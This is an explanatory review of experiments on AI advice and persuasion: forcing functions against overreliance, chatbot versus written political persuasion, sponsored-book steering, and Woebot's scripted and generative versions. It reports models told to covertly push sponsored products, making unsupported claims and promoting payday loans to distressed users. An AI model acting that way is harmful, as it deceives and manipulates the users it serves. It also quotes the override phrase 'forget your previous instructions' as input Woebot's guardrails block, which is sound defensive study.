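Deciding first is evidently not enough, since everyone in the loan experiment did so and many still gave up right answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether adding friction helps. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in four versions: plain, with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the reasoning but not the final answer. Participants could not reply to the advice.

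On the logic questions, RSR was 0.44 with plain advice, 0.56 with the reminder, 0.62 with highlighting and 0.63 with the answer withheld. These figures can't be compared with those from the loan experiment, because Bo and colleagues also counted cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first. In the jars task, withholding the answer left people to do the last step of the calculation themselves. RSR rose from 0.15 to 0.43, but people's use of good advice fell from 0.91 to 0.67, counting any move towards the advice as reliance. Many seem to have decided that using the advice wasn't worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

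Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between using good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. It was also the easiest version to read. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may fade as users learn to ignore it, a familiar problem with hospital alerts.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, moved the check earlier. Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside their work, much as agents ask for approval before they act. In this experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just pressed "Proceed".

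The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors and the group asked "what if" missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who pressed "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, which goes beyond the evidence. In their regression, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, that question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, so their ratings did not show what worked.

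Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how such questions might help. Some of them went back to the source material and to steps they had skipped because of the questions. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start, but then noticed that the plan relied on information the source didn't contain.

Time pressure also affects whether thinking first helps. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents about polluted water and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some could use an open chat from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all. People who began alone tended to write better essays when they had 30 minutes, but those with early access did better when they had ten. The study measured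 reasoning quality, not error detection, but it suggests that a rule to think first can backfire when people are rushed. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) draws on this result to argue that designers should focus on arranging AI help so that users stay involved in the thinking.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* reports no test of forcing as a defence against manipulative design in a multi-turn conversation.

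### Thinking first and choosing less

The designs that helped in the meal experiment changed the timing of the advice but not the photograph, the explanation or the available answers. A menu that only reduces the user's choices is a different kind of change, and it can remove the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

The meal experiment shows how this could happen. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so if a photograph showed rice and the list didn't include it, an attentive user could see why the advice was wrong. A screen with only a "Replace the carrots" button would hide that information, and a 30-second wait before pressing the button would not restore the missing list. Similarly, a travel app that showed one of the false Copenhagen prices beside a "Book" button, with no way to look elsewhere, would be narrower than the chat and would make the error harder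 to catch.

No experiment has compared these two kinds of structure directly, and hiding information isn't always harmful. When Bo and colleagues hid the AI's conclusion but left its reasoning, people resisted bad advice more often. In the loan experiment, the people who saw only a verdict kept more correct answers than any other group. But someone can keep a correct answer by ignoring the AI in general, without noticing any particular mistake, and that habit reduces accuracy when the AI is usually right.

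The effort of checking may explain much of this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance without forced checks. It argues that earlier experiments missed the effect because checking the AI took about as much effort as doing the task. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking was easier than solving the problem alone. A structured interface can make checking easier if it puts the relevant evidence next to each claim. *AI Watchdog* also describes a tool that split data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, and users became better at verifying and correcting the results.

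## Political persuasion by conversation and by written message

The experiments described so far tested whether people follow an AI that happens to be wrong. An AI can also try to change someone's mind. Replacing a chat with a menu or a fixed page of text would weaken its influence if back-and-forth makes it more persuasive, but would achieve little if a written message persuades just as well. Several experiments have compared the two formats on political opinions, with conflicting results.

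### The largest comparison

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with one of 19 language models. The models had instructions to argue for the position. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

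In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-4.5 wrote them in the other. These participants couldn't reply, but they also received one short text while the others received several messages, so the comparison varied the amount of argument as well as the interaction.

GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points towards its position, relative to the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation another 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive. (The first figure looks too low, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

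Suppose people in the control group rate a policy at 50 out of 100 on average. Readers of GPT-4o's message would then rate it at about 56, and people who chatted with GPT-4o at about 59. Three points is a small difference in one person's opinion, but a campaign that chose a chatbot over a leaflet would get about 41% more persuasion from each person who used the chatbot. The 41% compares average changes in ratings, not the number of people who changed their minds. It also depends heavily on how well the written message works. If the message moved readers by only three points, three extra points would double the effect.

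Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, which they present as evidence of lasting change. Their supplementary results show that, among people who answered both surveys, the effect of the conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while the effect of the written message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The conversation's advantage had almost disappeared, and chance alone would rarely produce that much narrowing. The estimates after a month are imprecise, so the conversation could still have an advantage of about a point. Even so, its extra influence may matter more for a decision someone makes the same day than for what they believe a month later.

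### Three experiments with no clear winner

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in the United States. One had 1,862 participants and concerned immigration. The other had 1,819 and concerned political topics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
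- a single message tailored to the person's background, such as their age, religion and party;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

Most of the persuasion groups moved by 2.5 to 4 points relative to control groups, which read or chatted about board games. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. The interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the interview would persuade people most and the generic message least.

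To check whether the four formats also differed in substance, they had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text or conversation in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily across formats. That makes this a cleaner test of back-and-forth than the UK comparison, although GPT-4 also knew the person's background in both kinds of conversation.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment from the German research institute ZEW that tried to move people's views on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Participants started on one side or the other. One group chatted with GPT-4o, another with a human who would earn $1 for succeeding, and a third read a list of arguments. GPT-4o and the human persuaders could draw on the same list. Each group had about 280 people.

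People who read a written message changed their opinions most, followed by those who chatted with the AI and then those who chatted with a human, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Participants enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their concerns best. Neither predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source.

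All three groups in this experiment saw arguments, so there was no control group without them. Because nobody started in the middle, some of the movement towards it may be random variation in people's answers. That variation should affect all three groups about equally, so it doesn't explain why the chat didn't shift views more than the text did.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, tried to get closer to everyday conversation. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. One hundred participants then discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, half with a human and half with a GPT-4 bot. The other hundred read a paragraph about each question, written by a human for half of them and by the bot for the other half. All participants knew whether their partner or writer was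 a human or a bot.

People who chatted with the bot changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2%), and people who read its paragraphs changed 46 of 250 (18.4%). Humans did slightly better than the bot in both formats, but that difference wasn't significant either. Havin and Kleinman take this as strong evidence that the format doesn't matter, which is too confident for groups of this size. The study also had no group without discussion or text, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. The formats may still differ despite the similar totals. In the chats, people tended to change answers their partner had disagreed with, as expected if they were persuaded. Readers of the bot's paragraphs sometimes changed answers the bot had agreed with.

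### Why the results might differ

The four comparisons used different models, different texts and very different numbers of people.

| Experiment | Model | Conversation | Written text | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 2 to 10 turns | 200 words | Thousands |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | 6 turns | One message, generic or tailored | Just over 300 per group in each experiment |
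| Walter | GPT-4o | Live chat drawing on a list of arguments | The same list | About 280 per group |
| Havin and Kleinman | GPT-4, with GPT-4o shortening its messages | Open chat about five questions | One paragraph per question | 50 per group |

Sample size could explain much of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between formats, so they should have detected a fixed three-point advantage for conversation. But if conversation makes any argument 40% or 50% more persuasive, it would add only one to two points to effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and they could easily have missed that. The two smaller experiments would have been even less likely to detect it.

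The topics may also matter. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, whereas the UK experiments included hundreds of issues that people may have thought about much less. Among UK participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, an average conversation moved opinions by 15.2 points. Argyle and colleagues also argued against people's existing views, but moved them by at most a quarter as much. When opinions move so little, any advantage of one format over another is hard to detect.

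The American conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine minutes in the UK. They used GPT-4, an older model than the two that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with written messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, so changing how the developer trained the model made about as much difference as letting people talk to it.

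### Would a longer text close the gap?

The remaining explanation is that conversations contain more material. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions for persuading people, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The model was most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

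Some of the other results fit this account. In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments, and the interviews persuaded poorly. Walter's list of ten arguments did at least as well as the AI's chats, which used a median of five. Havin and Kleinman's bot had to cover five topics in short messages, so it had little room to build a case on any of them.

If each claim in a written message also added 0.30 points, the message would need about ten more claims to close the 2.94-point gap and twelve to close the 3.60-point gap. Those could fit in a few hundred extra words. But the average conversation in the UK experiments contained only 5.6 claims, which would be worth 1.7 points at that rate. Unless the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 contained many more claims than average, something else must have contributed to the gaps. The models may have chosen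 claims that addressed each person's doubts, or having to reply may have kept people's attention.

More argument doesn't always help. In Walter's AI chats, each additional argument was associated with less movement towards the middle. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have kept arguing with the people who resisted it most. Readers can also lose patience with a long page, whereas a chat delivers the same material a little at a time.

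A direct test would have one group of people chat with a model and another group read the model's side of those chats. Both groups would get the same claims, but only the first could reply. None of these experiments did that, so a long text might persuade nearly as well as a conversation, but nobody has shown that it would.

If a chatbot persuades people mostly through the amount of material it presents, a menu that leads to long, one-sided articles would keep much of the chatbot's influence. A chatbot that gives short answers would lose some of its influence, even though users could still type whatever they liked.

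### Short replies and expert opponents

A study with a different purpose provides good evidence on short answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

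The AI's strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at points in their own conversations. This raised their average to 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

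The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7p over a control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

One version of the AI was limited to a debater's length and speed, with replies of about 50 words sent after about a minute and a half. The unrestricted version averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, so it only tied with the coached debaters. It lost much of its advantage even though the conversations had as many turns as before.

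This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a limit on output alone, but it restricted both length and speed, so either could have caused the drop. The models also followed the length instruction only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A slow chatbot with short replies still moved opinions by nearly ten points, so adopting both limits would reduce a chatbot's influence but leave it substantial.

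The study had no written-message group, so it can't show how much of the AI's success came from conversation. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

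All these experiments measure how far opinions moved, regardless of the cause. Someone persuaded by an accurate crime statistic gets the same score as someone persuaded by an invented one, although only the second person was deceived. A higher score for conversation therefore doesn't show that conversation is more manipulative.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the AI models, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

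The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across all the settings, inaccurate claims had no detectable effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of models producing more claims. They still matter because they can leave a person with false beliefs, even if true claims would have changed their opinion just as much. People are also bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

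This gives designers a better reason to restrict output than the persuasion scores do. An editor can check a fixed page once, before anyone reads it, but can't check dozens of new claims in every live conversation. This only protects readers if the editor is honest, since a dishonest editor can use a fixed page to show everyone the same lie.

The case for restricting input looks weaker. Giving the models personal information, such as participants' age, politics and reasons for their views, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Forms that keep users from disclosing such details would therefore do little to reduce the effect of this kind of political argument. They might do more against appeals to loneliness or fear, which these experiments didn't set out to test.

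Accurate persuasion may still be manipulative, however. Walter told the human persuaders not to lie, but also not to reveal that they were trying to change their partner's opinion. Their partners might have listened differently if they had known. People who use an ordinary chatbot may also not know what its owner wants them to believe or, as in the book-shopping experiment, to buy. A test for manipulation would need to record whether the AI misled or pressured people, and whether they kept their new opinion after learning what it had been trying to do.

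## Choosing a book through search and through chat

Online shops already sell prominent places in their search results. A shop with a chatbot could also have it recommend products that sellers have paid to promote, and customers might never know. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much this can change what people pick.

In one experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Software picked a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. Because it picked them at random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and people unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

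### The five groups

- Search: participants typed a query and got 50 results, ten to a page. Two sponsored books came first on each page.
- Plain chat: participants talked to a language model that searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. Each book had its original catalogue description.
- Persuading chat: the screen was the same, but the model wrote the descriptions. It had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was sponsored.
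- Labelled chat: the model had the same instructions to persuade, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and software put a "Sponsored" label on them.
- Covert chat: the model had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

Each chat participant got one of five models at random, three of them American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). Companies have released stronger models since the experiment ran in January and February 2026.

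After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the $1.

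### What people chose and noticed

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

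Instructing the model to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. The effect appeared with models from more than one company. With this instruction, the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models could be due to chance, since there were about 80 people per model.

Most people in the persuading chat noticed no bias. Those who did identified the books the model favoured with 80% accuracy. In the search group, people who reported bias were barely better than chance at naming the sponsored books. The covert instructions reduced the model's success by about a third but roughly halved the detection score.

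Salvi and colleagues argue that people in the persuading chat were genuinely convinced, because they kept their book about as often as people in the other groups. That conclusion seems too strong. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much, which suggests that few of them wanted their book badly. People may be easier to steer when they don't much care about the outcome, so the results might not apply to choosing a car or a pension.

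The reaction to the truth was also larger than it first appears. The share keeping their book in the persuading chat fell by only about five points, but most people in that group had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 who had kept their book, 26 gave it up after learning about the sponsorship, or about one in six. In the search group it was about one in thirteen. (Participants made these choices expecting a real e-book. The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the retail price instead.)

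### Persuasion or conversation?

Moving from search to plain chat made no reliable difference. The estimated increase was 4.4 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 13. Besides adding conversation, the move to chat cut the number of books users saw at a time from ten to five and had the model word the catalogue query for them.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness, not the conversational format, is the main cause of the effect. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Chatting with a model that wasn't told to persuade had little effect, but nobody in the search group saw persuasive text, so the experiment doesn't show whether persuasion would work as well without a chat.

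The experiment doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from the conversation and how much from the model's descriptions of the books. A sixth group could have tested this by using the search page with descriptions that a model had written to favour the sponsored books. If 55% of that group had chosen a sponsored book, the descriptions would explain most of the effect. If only 30% had, the persuasion would depend heavily on the conversation.

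The descriptions may matter a lot, because the instructions told the models to do their persuading there. A search page has room for descriptions too. In the persuading chat, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. They gave rival books caveats, or flat summaries such as "A collection of cosmic horror short stories."

These two ways of playing down rivals were the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But neither tactic needs a conversation. The tactic with the next strongest association was linking the book to the reader's stated tastes, which probably works better when the reader has given more than a few search words. The experiments on political persuasion have also had conflicting results on how much conversation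 adds to a written message.

In the earlier *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with GPT-4 before a hypothetical purchase. They varied which product GPT-4 favoured, and estimated that about 36% of people would have switched products if it had favoured the other one. They also argued that ordinary adverts and rankings can't persuade people in the way a chatbot can, but they had no search group to test this, so the same question remains open.

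### Warnings and labels

Labelling the sponsored books, as shops already do, did not clearly reduce how often people chose them. In the labelled chat, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the persuading chat. The difference was not significant, and labels could plausibly have reduced the share by as much as 15 points or had no effect. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the labelled group took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the persuading group.

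The detection figures may make labels look less effective than they are. The survey asked participants whether they had noticed "any bias". Someone who had read the warning and seen the labels might reasonably have answered no, because the promotion was disclosed. The detection score of 35.1% therefore doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of people missed the labels.

A promotion may influence customers even when they notice it. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 61% of people noticed the steering, and it still had a significant effect on them. Customers can learn from a label that a seller paid to promote a book, but not that the model has left out the good points of the other four books, which they would have to look up themselves. In some of the labelled chats, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

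The labelled chat also shows that most of the effect didn't depend on hiding the sponsorship, though some of it may still have been manipulation. In the persuading chat, the models often made claims about a sponsored book's reception that the catalogue didn't support, and occasionally made claims that it contradicted.

### What a narrow interface would change

A narrow interface could keep adverts out of the model's answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising already works roughly this way. Users on the free and cheapest plans may see adverts below the answer, labelled and visually separated from it. OpenAI says the adverts do not influence the answers. If so, the 61.2% figure shows what a company could do with a chatbot but does not describe ChatGPT's current adverts.

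Advertising is growing, however. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reported that the marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found adverts on 25% to 30% of shopping-related queries. In October, Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI was trying more formats, including display adverts.

Separation is harder when adverts reach the model through its tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) studied servers that supply agents with data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They found adverts on only 0.57% of the open servers they checked, but just 9.3% of those adverts carried an explicit sponsored label. Whether the user sees the advert or its label then depends on what the model writes. Pouryousef and Montazer propose marking each sponsored item in the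 data, so that the user's app can show the mark whatever the model writes. Ordinary software would then enforce disclosure, as it did in the labelled chat, where the model could still write a glowing description beside the automatic labels. Full separation would also require stopping the model from writing the sales pitch.

Comparable listings, with the same fields and a catalogue description for every book, would stop the model from giving the sponsored book a paragraph and the others a line. The plain chat had such listings, which suggests that a shop could keep the conversation and standardize only the descriptions. But Salvi and colleagues didn't test this with a model told to persuade, and such a model could move its pitch into its ordinary replies.

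*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on language models, without human participants. A travel assistant had instructions to favour certain airlines and could recommend a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%.

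The table probably contributed little, because the same message also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. A message with a similar rule and no table brought the rate down to 2.4%. Most of the reduction seems to have come from giving the model a clear criterion. Travellers can easily state a criterion for flights, where price matters most, but it is harder to say what makes one novel better than another.

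Fixed listings are also easier to audit. An inspector can repeat a search and count how often sponsored books come first. Auditing chat means judging whether each reply favours the sponsor, and automated judgments vary. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies about flights, one labelled 47% as recommending the sponsored flight and another labelled 71% that way.

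Outsiders can already audit adverts that are shown separately from a chatbot's answers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see adverts. To detect sponsors' influence on the answers themselves, they would also have needed to know what ChatGPT would have written without a sponsor.

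The drawback of a narrower design is less clear. People in the plain chat rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search, but they were no more confident than search users that their book suited them. People in the persuading chat also gave an average rating of 4.16, so a shop that relied on customer satisfaction would not detect that its chatbot was steering people.

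### What it would leave in place

Ranking can influence people's choices even without persuasion. In the plain chat, listing the sponsored books first raised their share from the 20% expected by chance to 26.8%. This effect was small compared with that of persuasion, but almost nobody noticed it (the detection score was 3.6%). The search ranking was just as hard to notice but had no clear effect on choices.

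This experiment also ranked books more fairly than a real shop might. The software picked books by how closely they matched the query, then chose at random which of them would be sponsored. A real shop could rank a worse or more expensive product first, or leave out competing products. If a sponsor has paid for all five books on a menu, every customer who buys one will choose a sponsored book, even if the descriptions are neutral. An auditor would have to check which books the shop had excluded as well as the order of those it showed.

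Comparing options also fails to protect users when the product is the problem. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A table of payday lenders would make their fees easier to compare, but every option in it would still be a payday lender. A narrow interface would help here only if its designer left those loans out.

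## A therapy chatbot in scripted and generative versions

A therapy chatbot talks to people who are anxious or depressed, and a bad reply could make their condition worse. Developers used to limit that danger by writing every reply in advance. A language model can tailor its replies to what a person says, but nobody can check them all beforehand.

Woebot Health tested scripted and generative versions of its chatbot, Woebot, which led people through short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from October 2023. For two weeks, 79 adults in the United States used a scripted version of Woebot and 81 used a version with language-model parts.

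Both versions followed the same fixed sequence. Woebot asked how the user felt and why. If the user felt bad, it restated the problem, checked the restatement with the user, and started an exercise called the Thought Challenger, in which the user wrote down a negative thought, identified the distortion in it, and worked out a more balanced one. Users in a good mood listed three things they were grateful for.

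The trial compared two fixed workflows, one of which used a language model to interpret what people typed and to word the replies. People could type freely at several points in both versions, so the trial didn't compare a narrow interface with an open conversation.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose Maya is using the generative version and types, "My boss ignored me all day and I feel useless." Her message goes through these steps:

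1. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, looks for concerning language. Its training instructions defined this as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to recent action. If it flagged Maya's message, the software would offer her a list of helplines and would not send the message to the language model.
2. Another classifier checks that the message is on topic. Requests for help and typos such as "maybr" pass. Gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" do not, and Woebot steers the user back to the exercise.
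3. The software puts the message into a prompt with a short set of rules. They tell the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions. If the model can't answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.
4. Filters from Microsoft, which hosted the model, check both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, such as hate or self-harm.
5. Ordinary software checks that the reply has the expected format and contains no banned words.
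6. Maya sees the reply, which might be "It sounds like being ignored at work has left you feeling useless. Is that right?" If she agrees, the Thought Challenger begins.

Maya never writes directly to the model, and the model can't create a new kind of exercise for her. But much of this protection still depends on the models working as intended. No check after step 3 specifically looks for a diagnosis or medical advice, so unless the reply contains a banned word, the app relies on the model to follow its instructions. The definition in step 1 is also narrow. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them hasn't stated a clear intent, so the classifier might let the message through.

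### What the trial found

| Measure | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Problems restated correctly | 69% (178 of 258) | 98% (286 of 292) |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with Woebot after two weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average days of use | 9 | 10 |
| Average sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Average exchanges | 342 | 267 |

Users judged whether Woebot had restated their problem correctly. The gap of 29 percentage points in their answers is unlikely to be chance, even though many of the statements came from the same people. The gap also matters in practice, because a bot that gets the problem wrong may have the user work on the wrong thing. But restating what someone has just typed is easy for a language model, and it doesn't show that the model can help.

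Better understanding didn't make people noticeably more satisfied or attached to Woebot. They may not have known which version they had. In the generative group, 66% guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone had to pick one of the two, this means about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version needed fewer exchanges because it was more efficient. That could be right, but people may also have had less to say to it.

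After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 replies that the model had generated. They found no advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. They did find four replies that they considered undesirable. Three were in Spanish and went to one user, who had answered a prompt with "bien". (The paper's discussion of its limits calls these a "guardrail break", although the official count of failures is zero.)

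The remaining reply is more troubling. When a user said only that they were "hungover", Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." That would be a bad thing to tell someone with a drinking problem, but it broke none of the rules the reviewers were checking. The perfect score therefore covers only four specific kinds of failure.

It is also weak evidence about rare failures. Finding none in 2,207 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 740. A product that sent a million replies could therefore produce more than 1,300 failures. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it treats the replies as independent, although they came from only 81 people.

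All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, whose staff also reviewed the replies. The authors ran no statistical tests of the differences between the groups, because the trial was too small to detect most of them reliably. They also excluded the people for whom the guardrails matter most, those who had a suicidal plan or intent or had attempted suicide in the previous year. The classifier still flagged at least one message from about 20 people in the generative group and 13 in the scripted group, but the review of generated replies couldn't show how many worrying messages the classifier had missed.

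The main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was already old in 2023. Newer models would probably follow the rules more reliably and write fewer clumsy replies. Two weeks of short exercises also gave the model little opportunity to drift, as models can in long emotional conversations. Above all, the trial did not measure whether either version reduced depression or anxiety.

### Which kind works better?

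Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies, nine of scripted bots and six of bots built on language models. They measured benefit as the difference in scores between the chatbot group and a comparison group, divided by the typical spread of scores. For example, if scores on a depression questionnaire have a typical spread of five points, an effect of 0.27 is a difference of about 1.3 points.

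| Symptom | Type of bot | Studies | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the effect of scripted bots on depression was statistically significant. The estimates for generative bots are higher but extremely uncertain, so the results don't show that generative bots are ineffective. With only three studies, the interval for depression on the same questionnaire runs from almost four points worse than the comparison group to almost eight points better.

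When Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of bot directly, generative bots had an advantage of 0.10 for depression and 0.53 for anxiety, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their conclusion that the difference has no practical significance goes too far, because the depression data are compatible with a substantial advantage for either kind.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Three of the five anxiety studies of generative bots compared them with human care, while scripted bots were mostly compared with self-help reading or no treatment. Matching a counsellor would be more impressive than beating no treatment, because a bot that beats no treatment might still be no better than a book. Scripted bots had no reliable advantage over reading material for depression. The studies also differed in length and in the people they recruited, so a difference between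 the two sets of results need not come from the technology.

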